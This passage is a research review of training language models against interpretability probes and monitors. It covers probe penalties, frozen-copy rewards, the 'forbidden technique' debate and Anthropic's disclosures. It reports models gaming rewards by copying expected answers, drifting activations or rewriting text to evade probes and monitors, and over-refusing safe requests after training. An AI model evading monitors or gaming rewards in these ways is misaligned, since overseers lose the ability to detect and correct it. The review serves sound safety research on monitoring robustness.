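These AUROCs come from examples similar to those used to fit the probes. On MASK, a dishonesty probe scored only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after it. Training barely changed the score, but the probe was not a reliable detector on MASK even before training.

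The models often became harmless without refusing. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests at the checkpoints that Libon and colleagues selected. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other responses were broken text, especially from Mistral. After the honesty training, the models' answers stayed coherent.

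This could be because the objective penalizes harmful activations but does not describe a good answer. The objective may also make it harder to undo the change by removing the model's tendency to refuse. Removing that tendency raised an ordinary Llama 3 model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained against updated probes by only −0.03 to 0.07.

### A frozen copy of the whole model

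Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with the same two models and also used the score as a reward. They measured harmfulness along the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe answers. In their main version, they computed the score by running each new answer through a frozen copy of the original model.

The reward penalized each token by the sum of its own harm score and those of later tokens, with smaller weights on tokens further ahead. If the weight halves at each step, scores of 0, 2 and 1 give the first token a penalty of 0 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. This discourages wording that leads toward a harmful answer, even if the wording itself is not harmful.

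The table compares this method with the approach of Libon and colleagues. Harmfulness is again measured by the StrongREJECT score. The safe requests come from XSTest, which includes harmless questions that look dangerous.

| Model | Training | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | AUROC of original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral | Gradients through updated probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
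| Mistral | Reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama | None | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama | Gradients through updated probe | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama | Reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

The reward from the frozen copy nearly eliminated harmful answers and left the original probe almost as accurate as before, but the models refused more safe requests. The table may understate this increase in refusals, because Fel and colleagues only considered versions that answered at least 80% of these requests. On other XSTest requests not used in the selection, the share answered fell from 91% before training to 67% for Mistral, and from 89% to 81% for Llama.

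At first, the success of a frozen reader seems to contradict Libon and colleagues' finding that frozen probes fail. But the two experiments froze different things. Let h_θ(x) be the activations that the model in training computes for text x, and h₀(x) those of the original model. Libon and colleagues' frozen probe had the score

w·h_θ(x) + b

Only w and b were fixed. Training could lower the score of a harmful answer by changing h_θ. In the version with a frozen copy, the score was

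w·h₀(x) + b

Here every part of the calculation is fixed, so a given text always gets the same score. Training can lower the average score only by making the model write different texts. Fel and colleagues also tried a fixed probe with gradients through the model's own activations. Like Libon and colleagues, they found that this approach stalled, with harmfulness between 0.53 and 0.62.

Blocking gradients may matter more than freezing the copy for keeping the original probe accurate. When Fel and colleagues rewarded the model with scores from its own changing activations, but passed no gradients through them, the original probe still had an AUROC of about 0.84. When they instead trained the model on a frozen copy's scores and added a loss with gradients through a probe on the model's own activations, the added loss lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10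 on Llama, to 0.74. Each comparison is a single run, but the results agree with those from the arithmetic task.

Libon and colleagues wanted to train on activations because a capable model might learn to produce good outputs without being aligned. A frozen copy is less suited to this purpose because it processes only the text. If the trained model represents something that the text does not reveal, the copy cannot detect or discourage it. In this respect, the copy works more like a text classifier built from the original model's activations than like a monitor of the trained model.

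### What happened in longer runs

The results in the table come from runs of at most 50 updates. Fel and colleagues continued some runs to see what further optimization would do.

With the frozen copy, they trained Mistral for 400 updates and Llama for 1,000. The measured harmfulness stayed at 0.01, and the original probe still had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86. But the models' answers to harmful requests turned into long moral lectures or chains of repeated refusals that ran to the length limit. The share of safe requests the models answered fell to 40% for Mistral and 58% for Llama. The harmfulness score and the probe did not reveal this decline.

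Passing gradients through an updated probe also damaged the text in long runs, turning some answers into strings of repeated word fragments. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, meaning it ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not. The information remained linearly readable, since new linear probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.87 across the layers and nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher.

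Checking another layer with an old probe did not solve the problem. The training loss used a probe at layer 19, but the original probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onward because the gradients also changed earlier layers. An overseer's spare probes at other layers may therefore become less accurate too.

### Choosing training examples with a probe

A probe can also influence training by selecting the examples. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, did this with Gemma-3-1B, a small language model without alignment training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe selected the least toxic reply as the preferred answer and the most toxic as the rejected one. Wehner and Fritz then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they chose pairs with a separate text classifier.

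They tested the results with probes that had played no part in training and with new probes fitted afterward.

| How they chose the pairs | Toxic replies | AUROC of unused probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic replies 23% of the time, so all three methods helped. Training with the text classifier reduced toxicity the most, which is unsurprising because the same classifier measured the outcome. It was also the only method that made toxicity much harder to read from the model's representations. Training can therefore make a concept less readable even without using a probe.

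Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with a probe gives the model an incentive to preserve the features that the probe detects. But the model did not receive the probe's scores or any gradients from it. Whether a probe or a classifier chose the pairs, the model was trained only on which text to prefer. Pairs chosen by a probe may differ from those chosen by a classifier in a way that preserves these features, but the experiment does not identify such a difference.

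Wehner and Fritz also tried passing gradients through a probe. They trained the model to imitate toxic comments and added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss. On 100 test prompts, the model gave 38 toxic replies after ordinary training and 35 after training with the probe loss. The probes used in the loss had an AUROC of 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training, and new probes scored 0.957 to 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think that toxic and nontoxic texts both received lower scores but mostly kept their order. Libon and colleagues later found a similar shift.

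Accuracy fell much less than in Fel and colleagues' experiments, but the penalty had little effect on behavior. All the toxicity results come from a single run with a small model, and Wehner and Fritz describe them as noisy.

### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Goodfire's earliest experiment on this subject concerned hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. Checking such statements during reinforcement learning is slow and expensive, so Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as a cheaper substitute in *Features as Rewards*. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards.

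Prasad and colleagues started with answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, to questions about subjects such as history, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search, labeled the factual claims in these answers as supported or false. They then trained four probes to predict these labels. The probes used attention to combine information from several tokens, so they were not plain linear probes.

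1. The first finds factual claims in an answer.
2. The second estimates whether each claim is false.
3. The third scores attempts to retract a false claim.
4. The fourth scores attempts to correct one.

When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to choose whether to keep, retract or correct it, and then write a response. Its reward was the score from the third or fourth probe, multiplied by ratings for whether the response was legible and on topic. As in the harmfulness experiment, the probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model.

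The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model on 999 test questions. This figure includes the use of the probes while the model answers, with the best of 32 attempts chosen for each correction. Prasad and colleagues divided the reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
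| Corrections inserted into an answer prevent later false claims | 35 |
| Corrections fix the claims they address | 13 |

Training accounts for only part of the improvement, because the original model already had about 31% fewer hallucinations with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted into its answers.

The main advantage of probe scores was their low cost. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own account, reports that 360 training steps cost about $2,500, which would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini as the judge.

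According to Goodfire, the reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations, so they could also be used to choose among the 32 attempts. Goodfire takes this as evidence that changing behavior is far easier than changing representations. But the experiment did not test that comparison, because the frozen copy supplied the reward and the trained model could not increase it by changing its representations while writing the same text. The result shows that the probes still worked after this form of training. The later experiments, which passed gradients through the score, show that they may not work after another.

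## The dispute over using interpretability in training

Researchers were arguing about whether to use interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's internals) in training well before most of the experiments with probe penalties. Much of this argument was on the forum LessWrong. Some participants think developers should never train with these tools, while others think it depends on how developers use a tool in training and which other tools they keep out.

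### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, stated the objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts, but also some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In March 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned the objection into a rule against such training in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes the central passages of both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026).

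Mowshowitz argues that developers may train on a model's output, but never on the method by which the model produced it or the technique people use to examine that method. Developers use the technique to detect misbehavior. If they train on it, the model learns to defeat it, and they can no longer see what the model is doing when they most need to. Wehner and Fritz raise the same concern as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

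One version of the argument, in *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, compares training to natural selection. Suppose each round of ordinary training produces 100 bad habits and a monitor catches 90 of them. A penalty removes those 90 and leaves ten. After ten rounds, 100 hidden habits remain. When the next round adds 100 new ones, the monitor catches 90 of 200, or 45%, even though the monitor and the individual habits have not changed. The post proposes that developers evaluate the model before this training and trust the later version no more than the earlier one. This protects the evaluation, but it cannot reveal habits that appear only in the later version.

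The objection holds only if the model can misbehave in a way that the monitor misses and that training favors. The experiments by Fel and colleagues support the objection most clearly when gradients pass through the probe, which made the original probe much less accurate. New linear probes could still detect the behavior, so the models had not hidden it from every similar tool.

Mowshowitz's rule also depends on the technique still working after output-only training, and it may not. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study from the research organization FAR.AI, trained models to write Python functions in a setting where they could see the test case. Because of a penalty on length, the models could earn the most reward by copying the expected answer instead of solving the problem. The training used no probes, as the rule requires, but the AUROC of general deception probes on this cheating still fell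 from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe fitted to examples of the cheating scored 1.00. After training, the models were also more likely to describe such copying as acceptable, so they may have come to represent it as honest.

### Interpretability as a held-out test

A narrower argument is that developers should reserve interpretability for checking a finished model, just as they hold out test images when training a classifier. If developers train away visible misbehavior, they can still look for it in the model's written reasoning, and if they doubt the reasoning, they can look at the activations. One commenter on Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) points out that if developers have trained on the activations too, finding no misbehavior there could mean that it is gone or that it is now hidden there as well.

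How much this matters depends on how many independent monitors there are. Suppose monitors A and B each miss 10% of the ways a model could misbehave, and training removes everything that A catches. B is then useful to the extent that it catches what A misses.

| Ways that both monitors miss | Share of the remaining ways that B catches |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 90% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% (same blind spots) | 0% |

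Some LessWrong writers would therefore allow training on one method if other reliable methods stay out of training. They also warn that when developers train on one monitor, others can get worse with it. This happened to Fel and colleagues' original probes at different layers, so an original probe at another layer is a poor held-out test.

The independence of two monitors is also hard to measure, because measuring it requires examples of misbehavior that one of them misses. Researchers could test the compromise by training on one method until it fails to detect known misbehavior, then checking whether the reserved methods detect the same cases. If they failed too, allowing training on one method would be much harder to defend.

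Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questions whether there is a useful test to protect yet. He does not trust any existing lie detector, and considers Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published model assessments experimental. This weakens the argument as a description of current practice, but the worry remains that developers could spoil a tool before it becomes good enough to rely on.

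### Nanda's case for research

Nanda mainly defends doing the research, and is unsure whether using the results to train the most advanced models would be beneficial overall. Some goals may be easier to specify with a model's internals than with its outputs, such as that it behave well for the right reasons and not only because it detected that it was being watched. All training also optimizes an imperfect proxy for what developers want. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to accept this for outputs but forbid it for internals, and thinks that whether training on internals is acceptable depends on facts researchers have yet to establish.

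One of Nanda's arguments is that training tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss, so how robust a probe must be depends on the model's alternatives. The probe must be very robust if the model can do well only by defeating it, but if the model can also do well in an acceptable way, defeating the probe only has to be harder than switching to that alternative. This could explain why probe penalties worked in Fel and colleagues' arithmetic task, where the model could earn nearly the full reward without opening the forbidden file. It would count against this argument if models still evaded probes when honest solutions were easy to find and earned just as much reward.

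Nanda guesses that repeatedly refitting a probe during training would make the method more effective but also more dangerous. Training against one frozen probe may make only that probe fail, so a new one should work, but training against a long series of new probes may produce a representation that no such probe can read. The results of Libon and colleagues support the guess about effectiveness but not, so far, the one about danger, since new linear probes still worked after such training. They used small models and fairly short runs, so the danger could still appear with more training.

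People also disagree about how soon this matters. Nanda expects developers would need a large benefit to justify changing the complicated systems that train their best models. Commenters reply that adding a probe to the reward would be simple, and one estimates it would take a few days at most. Another commenter worries that companies will use any method that helps unless someone has already shown that it causes hiding, and believes companies should have to show that it doesn't. Nanda agrees that measuring the danger is a priority, but adds that showing a probe breaks is not enough, since the probe may not have been important for safety.

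### Does a reward only slow the problem?

*The Obfuscation Atlas* distinguishes two ways a model can keep misbehaving without triggering a deception probe. With obfuscated activations, the model writes deceptive text but changes how it represents that text internally. With an obfuscated policy, it writes different deceptive text that the probe doesn't detect, typically by including a justification for cheating. The study proves that standard reinforcement learning with a probe in the reward directly encourages only obfuscated policies, because no gradient passes through the probe. The activations drifted during training with or without the probe penalty.

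*No, detached linear probes won't save us* replies that this only delays the problem. Reinforcement learning is designed to optimize rewards that provide no gradient, and it can find a rare behavior if that behavior earns more reward. In the post's example, the probe is so good that only one in 10,000 of the model's attempts is an undetected lie. If each update raised the odds of such a lie by 10%, about half of the attempts would be undetected lies after 97 updates. The odds would start to rise only once the model had produced such a lie and it had received more reward than the honest alternatives.

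Commenters on the post object that a model's behavior and its representation can change separately. If training rotates every activation vector h into Ah and replaces each weight matrix W applied to it with WA⁻¹, the outputs stay the same because WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, but a probe with fixed weights reads the wrong direction. Only a gradient through the probe pushes the model directly toward such a change.

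The rotation also complicates another LessWrong author's suggestion that the danger depends on how shallow the measured features are. The author considers a probe safe to train on only if hiding what it measures would be harder for the model than giving up the misbehavior. A superficial sign of deception would be easy to drop, while a feature that the model needs for its own reasoning would be harder to disguise. But a rotation can move even an essential feature away from a fixed linear probe without impairing the model. The suggestion therefore works better for tools that developers refit, since a new linear probe can find the feature after any rotation.

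The evidence on using probes as rewards is mixed. One commenter on Nanda's essay expected a probe in the reward to do more damage than gradients passed through the probe, because the model would learn to evade many probes at once. Fel and colleagues found the opposite. Their original probes stayed much more accurate when the score served only as a reward. In a harsher test called *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe missed, so honest behavior could not earn the reward. When they compared the original and trained models on identical text, about 30% of the evasion remained, so some of it came from changed activations even though no gradient had passed through the probe.

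These results suggest that the alternatives available to the model matter as much as how the probe's signal reaches the weights. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that training could produce honest models if the probe penalty was large enough and another penalty kept the model's text close to the original model's. Longer runs would best test the claim that rewards only delay evasion. Fel and colleagues' longest run with a frozen copy did not ruin the original probe, although the model's answers got worse.

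### Byrnes's condition

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models. Byrnes thinks using interpretability to train them in a straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea unless the tools become good enough to detect every bad thought. But Byrnes defends a version of the practice for AI systems built more like brains.

The example is compassion. People can feel bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn a belief about the friend into a reward signal. In effect, the brain trains on a reading of its own internals. Byrnes thinks this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. As a simplification, the value of a plan could be

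v·h

where h represents what the person believes about the plan and v represents what the person wants. Rewards change v, while h changes only to make better predictions. A painful belief can change what someone wants without directly pushing them to stop believing it. In a language model, by contrast, the same training signal can change the weights that compute both.

Byrnes later added the caveat that although the separation stops the reward from directly creating a deceptive plan that the probe misses, it doesn't stop the system from learning to use one it already has. Suppose a deceptive plan gets a reward of 1, an honest plan gets 0.7, and setting off a deception probe subtracts 0.5. Deception that sets off the probe gets 0.5, so the system prefers honesty. But if the system happens to try a form of deception that the probe misses, it gets the full 1 and will repeat that plan. A more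 capable system would probably have more such plans.

Human compassion has the same weakness, and Byrnes acknowledges that it is less reliable in practice than in theory. The proposal also needs an AI system in which developers can separate the two kinds of learning. A commenter suggests gradient routing, a method that restricts training signals to chosen weights, but notes that language models may not have separate weights for desires. Scoring text with a frozen copy of the model meets part of Byrnes's condition, but the copy never learns, and Byrnes wants the beliefs to keep improving.

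### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by co-founder Thomas McGrath, proposes using interpretability to choose what a model learns from each example. He calls this intentional design. Developers currently train a model, test it, and adjust the training if they dislike the result. McGrath compares this process to steering a bus by looking in a fogged-up rear-view mirror.

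In McGrath's example, a model trains on text that solves arithmetic problems in the style of a pirate, so it gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate these lessons, Goodfire uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. For a feature with direction dᵢ and strength aᵢ, it computes

aᵢ(dᵢ·g)

where g is the gradient with respect to the activations, and averages the result over the text. This estimates how much the example's training signal involves each feature. A person, or a language model following written principles, could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate style.

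Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work, because training on the text still rewards talking like a pirate and the model learns to represent it another way. McGrath says that other methods avoid this by "not fighting backprop", which means changing what training favors instead of blocking it. The essay's main evidence is Goodfire's work on hallucinations, which does not show that developers can choose what a model learns from individual gradients.

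Critics responded in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), a discussion that Satya Benson started on LessWrong. Benson asked whether splitting the gradient into meaningful parts makes Goodfire's method different from the forbidden one. A user named JBlack answered that it would only if people could identify and correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the pressure moves to the parts they do not understand. The failure of simple deletion in Goodfire's example shows how this can happen. To answer JBlack, Goodfire would need to show that a rejected lesson stays out of the model's behavior through long training, including when the autoencoder no longer detects it.

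For the held-out test, McGrath also suggests training with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and testing with slower, more powerful ones, such as language models that answer questions about another model's activations. McGrath concedes that the tools may share assumptions about how networks represent information, which would limit their independence. McGrath calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in training the most advanced models.

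### Training that rewards readability

The objection is much weaker for losses that only make content easier to read. RECAP's loss would rise if the model hid a chosen word, so training discourages the model from hiding words as long as the labels are correct.

Losses that reward linear readability can undermine probes as a test even if they don't encourage the model to hide anything, because a positive probe result is then little evidence that the model uses the concept. A held-out test would have to measure what affects the model's output, since a second readability score could have the same problem.

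The danger returns if developers later penalize the concept they made readable. For example, they might train a model to represent deception clearly, then lower its reward whenever the probe detects deception. The first loss favors a probe that is accurate on labeled examples, but the penalty favors deception that the probe misses. Keeping both losses might preserve the probe's accuracy on the labeled examples while still allowing new kinds of deception that it misses.

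A commenter on Byrnes's post describes another way to reward readability: an automated process improves a model's written instructions instead of its weights. The instructions work only if the model can understand them, so people can probably read them too. Developers inspect the instructions only after training, so the process never adapts to what they would object to. The method would stop working if models came to understand instructions that people could not.

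### What developers say they do

Anthropic says in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organizations, that it does not train against monitoring of a model's written reasoning or activations, with two exceptions that both involve written reasoning. It had filtered some training examples from earlier models using their reasoning, and a technical error had given the code that assigns rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

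The report describes a version of the held-out test in which Anthropic keeps its main monitoring and audits out of training. When these checks reveal a problem, staff build a small separate evaluation to develop a fix, then train on a third set of data. The monitors still influence training indirectly, much as linear evaluation influenced the design of image encoders. Choosing the best of eight finished models by a monitor's score passes on at most three bits of information, while a reward on every attempt can pass on far more. Mowshowitz himself advises treating such bits of pressure as precious and using them wisely, which leaves some room for this practice.

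Anthropic also tested its monitoring of training episodes by having Mythos Preview rewrite examples of cheating to make them harder for the monitor to notice. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every type of cheating often enough to flag it as a severe issue. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits, the monitor no longer did so for about 40% of the types. Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistically harsh because it does not train against this monitor. The test used text rather than activations, but it shows that a monitor that resists one attempt can fail when a capable model gets many.

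Following such a policy can be difficult. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that its training did not directly encourage models' reasoning to look any particular way, but the April report disclosed that the technical error had affected that model too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that outsiders cannot trust a company's safety assessments if the company lacks procedures to prevent such mistakes, though it praises Anthropic for disclosing them. The February report also mentions that training can affect reasoning less directly, because new models learn from the transcripts of older ones, and some of the oldest had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

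OpenAI researchers have published evidence that models can learn to fool a monitor of their written reasoning when developers train them against that monitor. The finding is about text and is not a company policy on probes. Similarly, Nanda's essay is one researcher's view, not Google DeepMind policy.
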